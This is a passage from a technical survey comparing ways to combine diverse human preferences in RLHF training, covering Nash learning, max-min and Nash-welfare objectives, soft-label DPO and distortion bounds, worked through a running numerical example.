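Developers could change the rule or the data. Ge and colleagues propose a version of Copeland's rule that fills the ranking from the top, choosing at each step the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could place there. If everyone prefers one response to another, this rule never ranks the other one higher. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses are equal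 in size and spread evenly across all directions. Real datasets are unlikely to be this regular, but developers could reweight them to make them more so.

Averaging separate reward models avoids this failure. If every group's reward is higher for y than for y′, any weighted average of those rewards is also higher for y. The geometric pool can therefore reverse a unanimous preference only if the reference favours y′ or some group's reward model is wrong.

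### Soft labels and a geometric mean inside the loss

A developer who has several votes on each pair of responses can keep the vote share instead of the majority's choice. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls this share a soft label, written p̂, and orders each pair so that y_1 is the response with at least half of the votes.

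DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, uses the margin

h = β log( π(y_1)/π_ref(y_1) ) − β log( π(y_2)/π_ref(y_2) )

and minimises −log σ(h). An earlier variant, conservative DPO, weights the two possible verdicts by their vote shares and minimises −p̂ log σ(h) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−h). This is the Bradley-Terry fit to pooled labels again. Training stops widening the margin once σ(h) equals p̂.

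Furuta and colleagues replace the winner's likelihood π(y_1) with π(y_1)^p̂ · π(y_2)^(1−p̂), and the loser's with the same expression with the exponents exchanged. They do the same for the reference. In the ratio of winner to loser, the exponents subtract, leaving p̂ − (1 − p̂) = 2p̂ − 1, so the loss becomes

−log σ( (2p̂ − 1) h ).

A pair with a 50–50 split has no effect on training. A 95% label keeps nine tenths of the margin, and a 55% label keeps one tenth.

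Despite its name, this method has little to do with the geometric pool. The pool averages the probabilities that several policies give to one response, whereas Furuta and colleagues use a loss that averages the probabilities that one policy gives to two responses. Their method uses a single policy for all groups rather than pooling one from each.

The geometric version also changes the role of a soft label. In conservative DPO, a 70% label is the probability the model is trained to match, while in the geometric version it weakens training on the pair, and the loss still falls whenever the margin widens. In the running example, the scaling factors are 0.01 for A over C, 0.20 for A over B and 0.29 for C over B. If each response had its own free score, C's would rise fastest at first, in line with its Borda score. With unlimited training, A would end up above C, because the loss approaches zero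 only if the scores follow the majority in every pair.

Furuta and colleagues tested their loss on a small PaLM 2 model. On a dataset of everyday plans, such as how to see a film, a judge preferred the model's output to GPT-4's in 72% of cases, compared with 66% for DPO and 36% for conservative DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, where GPT-4 nearly always won, the figures were 4.7%, 4.0% and 3.8%. Conservative DPO predicted preference labels best of the three. Furuta and colleagues suggest that its plans were worse because it reproduces the whole distribution of preferences, while the test used only each model's most probable output.

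This evidence is about the quality of single answers. The soft labels were the confidence of a larger PaLM 2 model, which also judged the results, so the experiments don't show how the loss weighs the preferences of people who disagree.

### A game between policies

A single score per response forces all responses into one ranking, but majorities don't always form one. Most raters may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each rater is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore train a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. For two policies, let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a rater prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Training looks for

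π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. This is a game between two players who each choose a policy, and when both choose π*, neither can gain by switching. Such a pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, π* wins at least half of the time against every policy. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, it is therefore a maximal lottery, a voting rule that the mathematician Peter Fishburn developed systematically in 1984.

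Munos and colleagues illustrate the rule with three types of rater, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses and is indifferent about the others:

| Type | Share | Prefers | Probability of its preferred response in the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | y_2 to y_1 | 35% |
| 2 | 35% | y_1 to y_3 | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | y_3 to y_2 | 30% |

(The shares are one instance of their general formula.) The majorities form a cycle, so each response loses to another, and the Nash policy mixes all three. A reward model would put y_1 slightly ahead, and a policy trained on it without a penalty would always give y_1. Munos and colleagues conclude that the Nash policy fits diverse preferences better. The probabilities in the mixture come from the sizes of the majorities in the cycle, so they aren't proportional to the sizes of the types. Type 3 is larger than type 1, but its preferred response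 is less common.

Without a cycle, there is usually no mixing. In the running example, A beats both B and C, so the Nash policy without a penalty always gives A. A majority of 50.5% is enough for this, and the policy never gives group 2's favourite or the compromise. If group 1 shrank from 60% to 59% of the raters, C would beat both A and B, and the policy would always give C.

The same threshold exists for the other rules that end up with one response as the penalty vanishes:

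| Rule | Share of raters that group 1 needs for A to beat C |
|---|---|
| Average of the groups' rewards | 67% |
| Borda score | 62% |
| Nash policy or Copeland | 59% |

All three rules favour the compromise, since group 1 needs more than half of the raters under each, and the averaged reward favours it most. The figures for Borda and Nash depend on raters' inconsistency. If raters always followed their rankings, group 1 would need only a bare majority under both.

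Nash learning handles duplicates better than a reward model does. Six wordings of each answer wouldn't change A's victories, and maximal lotteries in general are unaffected by exact copies. But near-copies can change the result, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Suppose someone adds a wording of C whose reward is 0.05 higher for every rater, so that people would choose it over the original only 51% of the time. The new wording would narrowly beat A, and the Nash policy would switch from always giving A to always giving the new wording.

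### Nash learning with a penalty

Munos and colleagues also charge each player β times its policy's KL divergence from the reference. (They write τ for this penalty.) Against a fixed opponent π′, the win rate P(y ≻ π′) plays the part of the reward, so the formula for the best policy applies. In equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, which gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / β ).

There is exactly one such policy. In the running example it depends on β as follows:

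| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These values of β aren't comparable with those used for rewards, because two win rates can never differ by more than 1. With a large penalty, the policy still gives B often, and C leads because it does better against B. As the penalty falls, the policy stops giving B, and only the contest between A and C matters. The regularised game therefore resembles Borda when the penalty is large and majority rule when it is small, though even at β = 0.01 the policy gives the compromise 38% of the time.

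Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward, because the target moves with the policy. Two players who keep adapting to each other can circle around the equilibrium forever. Classical methods solve this by averaging all the past policies, but storing many copies of a large language model is expensive. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy π_t and the reference. Each step has two parts:

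1. Form the opponent, a geometric mixture of the two policies, π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ), where η is the learning rate.
2. Reweight this mixture by how well each response does against it, π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp( η P(y ≻ π̃_t) ).

The mixture is a geometric pool because its exponents sum to one, but it combines two stages of one model's training rather than the policies of different groups. Mixing pulls the policy back towards the reference at every iteration. If the policy has stopped changing, the two steps together give the equilibrium formula, except that the opponent is π̃_t instead of π_t. This difference vanishes as η approaches zero.

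Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule for η, the divergence of the equilibrium from the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, not only to an average of past ones. It is loose for small penalties, since at β = 0.1 it takes about 80,000 steps to fall to 0.01. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can set each response's probability exactly, which a neural network can't do.

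For language models they use an approximate version and choose the mixture's weights directly. They trained several models to summarise Reddit posts and had PaLM 2 Large compare the summaries with those of an RLHF model:

| Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| The current policy alone | 49% |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the reference | 60% |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.5 on the reference | 50% |
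| Mixture with a weight of 0.75 on the reference | 28% |
| The reference alone | 15% |

A policy that trains only against the reference learns to beat a weak opponent. All the trained models beat the reference in at least 94% of comparisons, so that test barely distinguishes them. Munos and colleagues warn against reading the table as showing that their method beats RLHF, because the two approaches used different learned models and the settings of each method were not tuned. The judge was also a single model with one set of preferences, so the experiment did not test the preference cycles that motivate the method.

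Halpern and colleagues report that several later methods use the same template, training a policy against opponents built from its earlier versions. They also describe a guarantee that no other rule based on anonymous comparisons has a smaller worst-case loss of average reward than maximal lotteries, though this depends on how raters' choices reflect their rewards.

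## The case for protecting the worst-off rater or objective

The average reward can be high even when one group gets almost nothing. Suppose group 1 in the running example grows from 60% to 70% of the raters, and the developer trains without a KL penalty. The average reward is then 3.07 for A, 1.31 for B and still 2.94 for C, so the policy that maximises it always answers A. Group 2 gets its worst response every time, although always answering C would lower the average by only 0.12.

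*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes this as a fault in the training objective itself, which favours whichever preferences are most common. One remedy is to keep the groups' rewards separate and choose the policy with a welfare function, a formula that turns the groups' average rewards into one score. Max-min welfare is the lowest of those average rewards. Nash welfare is their weighted product. (It shares only a name with Nash learning from human feedback.)

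| Rule, group 1 at 70%, no penalty | Policy | Group 1's average reward | Group 2's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | always A | 4.38 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 9% A, 91% C | 3.07 | 2.69 |
| Max-min | always C | 2.94 | 2.94 |

The idea behind max-min comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society should be judged by the condition of its worst-off member. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) applied max-min and Nash welfare to a model that wrote consensus statements for people who disagreed.

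### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for the policy that maximises

min_i E_π[ r_i(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Their method needs a record of who made each choice, but no group labels. The developer picks a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every rater to the model that makes her choices most probable, refits each model to its own raters' choices, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the policy, at each step estimating every group's average reward under the current policy and updating the policy to raise the lowest one.

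The result is still a geometric pool. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest weighted average, so the problem is to maximise over π and minimise over weights λ_i that sum to one. The order doesn't matter, because the objective is concave in π and linear in λ. For fixed weights, the best policy is the geometric pool with those weights, and it scores

β log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( Σ_i λ_i r_i(y) / β ).

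Max-min training therefore gives the geometric pool whose weights make this expression smallest. *MPO* (2025) uses the same relation to treat max-min as a generalisation of training on a weighted sum. In the example the two groups' rewards mirror each other, so each gets a weight of one half, however many raters it has:

| β = 1, group 1 at 70% | A | B | C | Group 1's average reward | Group 2's average reward |
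|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool, population weights | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 3.40 | 1.63 |
| Geometric pool, max-min weights | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

The objective compares averages over all prompts, so a group can still do badly on some prompts if it does well on others. Scoring each response by its lowest reward would be stricter, and in the example would produce C 90% of the time.

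Chakraborty and colleagues' first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. The experiment shows that a single reward can neglect a minority, but because a review can be both positive and short, it doesn't test what max-min training does when raters' preferences conflict.

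In the second experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of raters with different tastes, and the researchers varied the groups' sizes. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model:

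| Training | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the max-min rewards from an even mix of raters, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison. In that row, the second group's advantage is eight percentage points, measured on only 50 prompts.

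"MaxMin-RLHF" also proves what it calls an impossibility result for a single reward. A group's loss, compared with the policy it would have alone, has a lower bound proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The theorem explains why small, unusual groups do badly under pooled labels. It is a weaker argument for max-min than its name suggests, because when groups' best policies differ, any single policy, including the max-min policy, must be worse for some group than that group's own best policy.

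Training directly on the lowest reward doesn't always raise it the most. *APPA* (2026) studies training in which each group keeps its own data. Training on the lowest group reward made the groups' scores fairly even, but the worst-served group consistently scored lower than under APPA's own method, which adapts the groups' weights during training. A possible reason is that training on one group's reward at a time leaves out useful information from the other groups' rewards.

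### When the prompt names the group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to DPO. They compute the DPO loss on each group's comparisons and minimise the largest of these losses. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, which is also the name of an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.)

The algorithm keeps a weight α_g for each group. After drawing a comparison from group g, it multiplies α_g by

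exp( η · (N/N_g) · loss ),

where η is a step size, N the number of comparisons and N_g the number from group g. It rescales the weights to sum to one and then updates the policy, with a step proportional to α_g · N/N_g. Groups with a history of high losses thus gain influence, and the factor N/N_g makes up for drawing small groups less often.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most popular answer as the preferred one. Their method lowered the worst group's loss and narrowed the gap between groups compared with ordinary training. Data imbalance was only part of the problem. The two groups that needed extra weight had already done worst before preference training, and in simulations where groups differed in both size and preferences, reweighting by size alone helped less than the full method.

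But the prompt specifies which country the model is answering for, so the model can give Japan's answer to one user and Nigeria's to another. The method therefore ensures that training neglects no group, without having to settle a conflict between groups. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) does something similar for objectives. Its method, MAESTRO, puts the desired weighting in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and an adversary keeps shifting the training towards the weightings on which the current model performs worst. One run took about nine GPU hours, a tenth of the time needed to train a policy for each weighting. Neither method helps when people with different preferences must share one answer.

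### Multiplying utilities instead of probabilities

Write V_i(π) for group i's average reward under policy π. Nash welfare is

Π_i V_i(π)^(w_i),

a weighted geometric mean, which makes it easy to confuse with the geometric pool. The pool multiplies the probabilities that different policies give to one response. Nash welfare multiplies the rewards that different groups get from one policy. Nash welfare therefore maximises an average of the logarithms of the groups' average rewards, whereas the geometric pool maximises an average of the rewards themselves (less the penalty).

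| | Geometric pool | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities multiplied | π_i(y), for each response y | V_i(π), for the policy as a whole |
| Equivalent sum | Σ w_i V_i(π), less the KL penalty | Σ w_i log V_i(π) |
| Effect of doubling one group's rewards | more weight for that group | none |
| Effect of adding a constant to one group's rewards | none | can change the policy |

The last two rows assume that Nash welfare is maximised without a penalty. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Nash welfare's insensitivity to scale as a practical advantage, because developers don't have to tune the relative sizes of the rewards.

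The logarithm makes a gain count for more when it goes to a group that has little. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, at the optimum, each person's reward counts in inverse proportion to that person's current utility. With population weights, group i's effective weight is w_i/V_i. At the policy of 9% A and 91% C, the effective weights are 0.70/3.07 and 0.30/2.69, or 67% and 33% after rescaling. A and C have the same average reward at exactly these weights, so the policy can mix them. If the policy gave A more often, group 2's weight would rise and C would have the higher average reward.

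*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) places the average, Nash welfare and max-min in one family and gives all groups equal weight. With equal weights, Nash welfare would also always choose C here. In the paper's example, two equal groups score three responses (1, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 1). Pooled comparisons split 50–50 on every pair, so they can't identify the middle response as a compromise, but Nash welfare and max-min both choose it.

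That conclusion holds because Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that always give the same response. A coin toss between the two extreme responses also gives each group an average of ½, so both rules score it the same as the compromise. In the running example, C beats the coin toss because 2.94 is more than half of 4.38. Someone who objects to leaving a group with nothing on half of its requests would need a rule based on individual responses.

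### The zero point

Unlike averaging, Nash welfare depends on each group's zero point, which comparisons leave open, because a product changes when its factors shift. The running example sets the zero at each group's worst response, and other choices give other policies:

| Zero point for both groups | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| The average reward under the reference policy | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The worst response | 0.09 | 0.91 |
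| 10 below the worst response | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 32 below the worst response | 1 | 0 |

All four rows describe the same raters, who would answer every comparison the same way in each row. If the zero is set low enough, both groups look so well off that the relative difference between them hardly matters, and Nash welfare chooses the same response as the average. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to keep every reward positive and acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies, so their guarantees hold only for the constant they fix.

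The reference policy is a reasonable zero because each group's utility then measures what it gains from training. But a developer has to argue for that choice, since the comparisons don't support one zero over another. Groups also have an incentive to argue for a high zero. If group 2 alone raised its zero by 0.4, it would appear worse off and the policy would always answer C.

Shifting one group's zero changes the max-min result unless the other group's zero shifts by the same amount. If group 2's rewards were all 2 higher, max-min would give A 46% of the time. Max-min also depends on the scale of each group's rewards, so it requires the groups' rewards to be comparable in more ways than either of the other rules does.

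### Between the average and the minimum

A single parameter p connects the three rules. Xiong and Singh combine rewards as

r(y) = ( Σ_i w_i r_i(y)^p )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean of the rewards, and as p goes to −∞ it becomes the lowest reward. In the 70–30 example, p = 0.5 lowers A's combined reward from 3.07 to 2.15, while C stays at 2.94 because both groups score it equally. C ranks first for any p below about 0.9.

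The policies no longer combine by multiplication, because the exponential of this r doesn't split into one factor per group. No other formula that uses only the group policies can work either, because the combined reward depends on the zero point of the reward scale, and the policies don't contain that information. For example, adding 10 to every reward leaves both group policies unchanged, but at p = 0.5 it changes the combined rewards to 12.98 for A and 12.94 for C, which puts A first again.

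Xiong and Singh avoid the problem by using a series of ordinary averages to search for a policy. The developer sets a target, such as a reward of at least 2.9 for each group. Each round takes the average rewards so far and builds a new geometric pool, weighting the groups in proportion to how far they fall short of the target. In the example with a tiny β, if the first policy always answers A, the groups get (4.38, 0). Only group 2 falls short, so it gets all the weight and the second policy always answers B. The average is now (2.19, 2.19). Both groups fall short equally, so the third policy and all later ones always answer C, and the average climbs towards 2.94. In the theoretical version, the final policy draws one round's policy at random, which makes it a linear pool of geometric pools.

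Once a policy exists for each reward, the practical version needs almost no further training. Xiong and Singh tested it with Llama-2-7B on rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. At p = 0.5 it usually came closer to the target than fixed weights did. The results against max-min RLHF were mixed. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.03 with their method and −0.14 with max-min RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, it was 1.10 with their method and 1.15 with max-min RLHF. Max-min RLHF therefore did slightly better there on the criterion they had set, although they report that their method performed better overall.

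### Good on every objective

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum and change what goes into it. They call a response good on an objective if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r_i(y) − r_i^ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_i^ref is the reference response's reward. They train on

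u(y) = Σ_i log σ( r_i(y) − r_i^ref ).

Because u(y) is a sum of log-probabilities, exp(u(y)) is the product of the probabilities. If the judgements on different objectives are independent given the prompt and response, this product is the probability that y is good on all of them. Training with β = 1 then multiplies the reference policy by this probability, as Bayes' rule does when conditioning on y being good on every objective.

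Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two objectives, and another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw rewards have equal sums, because each pair of odds multiplies to 81. But their chances of being good on both objectives are 81% and 45%, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response by 1.8 to 1. The transformation also reduces the incentive to chase very high scores. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's odds by 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed reward.

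The reference response acts as a weight, since an objective with a low reference is soon satisfied and training then concentrates on the others. Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference when training for harmlessness alone, and the 85th percentile of the untrained model's responses to the same prompt when training for helpfulness alone. When they trained a small PaLM 2 model for both, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every distance from the reference policy. It also produced more responses above the median on both objectives. Part of the gain came from the model exploiting the reward models' errors less.

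However much a group likes a response, log σ never exceeds zero, so one group's enthusiasm can't offset another's objection. Below the bar, the function is almost linear, so a group that detests a response keeps nearly all its power to suppress it.

### Extreme groups and small samples

Under max-min, a tiny group can decide the outcome just by giving everything low scores. Suppose the example has a third group, with 1% of the raters, that scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5. Its preferences are mild, but it is almost always the worst off. Max-min now gives B 71% of the time and C 29%, and group 1's average reward falls from 2.94 to 0.85. The result under Nash welfare with population weights barely changes, with A 6% of the time and C 94%.

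A defender of max-min can measure how far each group's reward falls short of what its favourite answer would give it, instead of measuring the reward itself. When the model answers C, the third group then loses only 0.5, while groups 1 and 2 lose 1.44 each. The policy that minimises the largest loss always answers C. But this version rewards exaggeration. If the third group multiplied its rewards by ten, the policy would again answer B, with a probability of 45%. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the max-min objective may be "overly conservative" and offer a parameter that trades worst-case performance against the average, but they leave open how to set it.

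Inconsistent raters cause a related problem for methods based on the largest loss. A group that answers at random has an average loss of at least log 2 = 0.69, whatever the model learns, while a group whose choices are 95% predictable can have a loss as low as 0.20. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the random group, even though the model can't learn anything from its answers.

Neither a welfare function nor the geometric pool can detect from the rewards whether a group is badly off because it wants something false or harmful. Zhong and colleagues assume that someone has already decided which parties count and which of their preferences are admissible. It is reasonable to make that decision separately, but it matters more under max-min, because admitting one small group can change the policy for everyone.

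Small groups' preferences are also hard to estimate, and a rule can't protect a group whose reward model is wrong. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that max-min training served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank. Its method learns a representation that the groups share, so that data from the majority helps to model the minority.

Zhong and colleagues prove that such sharing can help if all groups' rewards depend on the same few combinations of a response's features and differ only in the weights they give those combinations. The part of the estimation error that grows with the number of features then shrinks as more groups contribute data. They also judge each policy by the least favourable rewards that remain plausible given the data, so that training doesn't rely on a reward estimate that happens to be too high. However, their bound assumes that every group supplies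 the same number of comparisons, so it doesn't directly cover a minority with far less data than the majority. A minority whose tastes depend on features that nobody else cares about would also gain little from sharing.

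## Does strength of preference count, and can it be measured?

The rules differ on whether a strong preference should count for more than a weak one. Averaged rewards, and therefore geometric pools, give more weight to groups with larger reward differences. The Borda score and Nash learning give each rater one vote per comparison. The case for counting strength is that a response can matter far more to some people than to others, as information about the Pell Grant does to students who can't afford college without it. But counting strength requires measuring it, and the usual data measure it badly.

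### The scale of a reward is a voting weight

When a developer averages rewards, group i's reward enters the policy as exp( r_i(y)/β ) raised to the power w_i. Multiplying all of the group's scores by k changes the exponent to k·w_i, which gives the group k times as much weight relative to the other groups. That is why doubling group 2's rewards put B ahead of A in the running example.

In a Bradley-Terry fit, the scale of the rewards depends on how consistently a group's members choose. Suppose members of group 2 rush and answer one comparison in ten at random. They would then choose B over A 94% of the time instead of 99%, and the fitted reward gap would fall from 4.4 to 2.7. Group 2 would lose more than a third of its influence over that choice, although its members want B as much as before. Disagreement within a group also shrinks the gap. If 70% of a group strongly prefer one response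 and 30% strongly prefer the other, the fitted gap is only 0.85, so a small group whose members agree can outweigh a large, divided group.

A developer can remove differences in scale by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, but this also sets the groups' weights. In the earlier veto example, 95% of raters preferred A by 0.2 and 5% preferred B by 8, and the geometric pool gave A 11% of the time at β = 0.1. With only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups a gap of 2, which amounts to majority rule. The average reward then favours A by 1.8, and the pool gives A almost every time.

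Normalising over many prompts is less drastic because it gives every group the same average strength but keeps the differences between prompts. Each group therefore has most influence on the prompts it cares about most. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it treats a group with little at stake on any prompt the same as a group with a great deal.

### One network, two winners

In the networks that Vojnović studies, the agents can count or ignore strength of preference without anyone having chosen either. Each agent trains its own policy and observes the policies of others. In every round, it shifts towards responses that are better than those of another policy, the challenger, but incurs a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reference and the challenger can each be either fixed or an average of the policies that the agent observes.

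His example has three agents with equal penalties and three possible responses:

| | Influence | Reward for y_0 | Reward for y_1 | Reward for y_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent | 2/8 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each of the two others | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent's influence is its long-run share of the network's attention. Vojnović writes it π_v, although it is a number and not a policy.

If we add the agents' rewards, the central agent contributes 2/8 × 6 = 1.5 towards y_0. The other two contribute 6/8 × 1 = 0.75 towards y_1, so y_0 wins. If only comparisons count, the central agent can contribute at most 2/8 × 0.5 = 0.125, because a certain win is 0.5 above an even chance. The other two choose y_1 over y_0 73% of the time, which is 0.23 above an even chance. They contribute 6/8 × 0.23 = 0.17, so y_1 wins.

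In Vojnović's analysis, the reference determines whether the agents reach a shared answer, and the challenger determines what that answer depends on. When the agents average the references and keep the challengers fixed, they all settle on the response with the highest value of

Σ_v (π_v/β_v) r_v(y).

When they average the challengers too, only comparisons matter. If each agent keeps its own reference, the agents generally go on disagreeing.

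Using a fixed challenger is not enough to make strength of preference count. If each agent scored a response by its win rate against a fixed challenger that gives all three responses equally often, no score could exceed 1, and y_1 would win again, by 0.18 to 0.13. The central agent's gap of 6 counts in full only with the raw scores of a reward model, which Vojnović's theorem also covers. The important choice for a developer is therefore whether to train on raw rewards or win rates.

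The weights π_v/β_v needn't reflect how many people each agent represents. Suppose a central agent gets a share a of each outer agent's attention and gives a share b of its attention to the outer agents. Its influence is a/(a + b), whether there are ten outer agents or ten thousand. In the example, a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, so its influence is 2/8. Vojnović also points out that an agent can raise its weight by rescaling a reward model that nobody else sees. When only comparisons count, the cap on each agent's contribution limits what it can gain this way.

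A strong enough preference can prevail even when influence runs only one way. If the central agent never updates and the others learn from it, each of the others ends up giving y_0 71% of the time and y_1 only 26%, despite preferring y_1. Each gives the central agent a weight of one fifth, which makes its own preference count five times. Its preference for y_1 has strength 1, so it counts as 5, which is still less than the central agent's preference of 6 for y_0.

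Vojnović tested the formula for the weights with three copies of a small language model. The dataset, HelpSteer2, has two responses to each prompt and human ratings of several attributes, and each copy trained on a different attribute. In the first run, the central copy had a quarter of the total influence but a penalty only a quarter as large as the others', which gave weights of 1, 3/8 and 3/8. In the second, the penalties were equal and the central copy had 70% of the influence. After 25 rounds, on the prompts where the weights changed the predicted winner, the copies' combined policy favoured the response with the higher weighted reward 94% of the time in the first run and 93% in the second.

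This supports the formula but is weaker evidence that the size of a reward difference matters. The central copy outweighed the other two together in both runs, so a weighted vote would often have chosen the same responses. The theory also predicts that the odds move faster on prompts with larger weighted reward differences. Speed and reward difference had correlations of 0.64 and 0.77, but the speeds clustered according to which response was ahead rather than varying smoothly with how far ahead it was. The experiment also tracked only the odds between the two rated responses, not what the models would write on their own.

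### Why comparisons hide strength

The central agent must prefer y_0 to y_1 by a reward gap of more than 3 for y_0 to win on added rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an agent with a gap of 3 chooses y_0 in 95.3% of comparisons, and one with a gap of 6 chooses it in 99.8%. So the outcome can depend on whether the agent's annotators would choose y_1 once in 20 comparisons or once in 400. Gaps this large are hard to estimate even when the annotators agree.

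When a developer mixes the labels of people who disagree, unlimited data may not help. Suppose 60% of raters prefer y to y′ by 3, and 40% prefer y′ by 6. Then y wins

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 57%

of comparisons, but the average reward difference is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, which favours y′. If everyone instead preferred y by 0.29, y would also win 57% of comparisons, and the average would favour y. The mixed labels are the same in both cases. With an even reference and β = 0.1, averaging the two groups' true rewards gives a policy that chooses y 0.2% of the time, while a reward fitted to the mixed labels gives one that chooses it 95% of the time.

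Halpern and colleagues explain that this can happen whenever the probability of a choice is not a linear function of the reward difference. The logistic function is steep near zero and almost flat at large differences, so doubling a large difference barely changes how often the preferred option is chosen but doubles the difference's effect on the average.

The gap between two answers' rewards in a Bradley-Terry model measures how reliably someone chooses between them, which isn't always how much she cares. For example, a copy editor may always pick the correctly spelled answer and forget it a minute later, while a patient may hesitate between two pieces of medical advice because both affect her deeply. The copy editor would have the larger gap, even though the patient cares more.

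### How much can a rule lose?

If comparisons can't identify the response with the highest average utility, we can still ask how far short of it a rule might fall. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by the rule's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

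They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows her own Bradley-Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ( s·(u(x) − u(y)) ). The number s is the same for everyone and says how sharply utilities determine choices. (Gölz and colleagues write it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) They consider one prompt and, for the bounds here, unlimited comparisons. Without a KL penalty, their results depend on the quantity

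D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

If each user makes one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D(s), and Nash learning achieves this minimum. Standard RLHF, which picks the Borda winner here, has a distortion of at most D(s)². For large s, its worst-case distortion is at least about s, which is twice the minimum.

| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee, D(s) | Upper bound for RLHF, D(s)² |
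|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because strong and moderate preferences then look almost the same.

The lower bound comes from a population in which every comparison is a tie. Let s = 5, and suppose 2.47% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other users value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority very slightly prefers the alternatives. These effects cancel to give a 50–50 split on every pair, so no rule can find response a except by guessing. But the average utility of a is 0.0247, 2.53 times the 0.0098 of each other response.

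Nash learning's guarantee has a short proof. Gölz and colleagues bound the curved logistic function by a straight line. If U is average utility, this gives

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ s · ( U(x)/4 − ℓ·U(y) ), where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s.

The same bound holds for policies. Let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the left side can't be negative. Therefore U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(s). The proof for RLHF uses such a bound twice, which is why the square appears.

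These are worst cases, so they don't show which rule does better on ordinary prompts. In the running example without a penalty, the Nash policy gives A, while RLHF gives C, which has the higher average reward. If we score each group's worst response as 0 and its best as 1, the Nash policy has a ratio of 1.12 and RLHF has a ratio of 1, the best possible.

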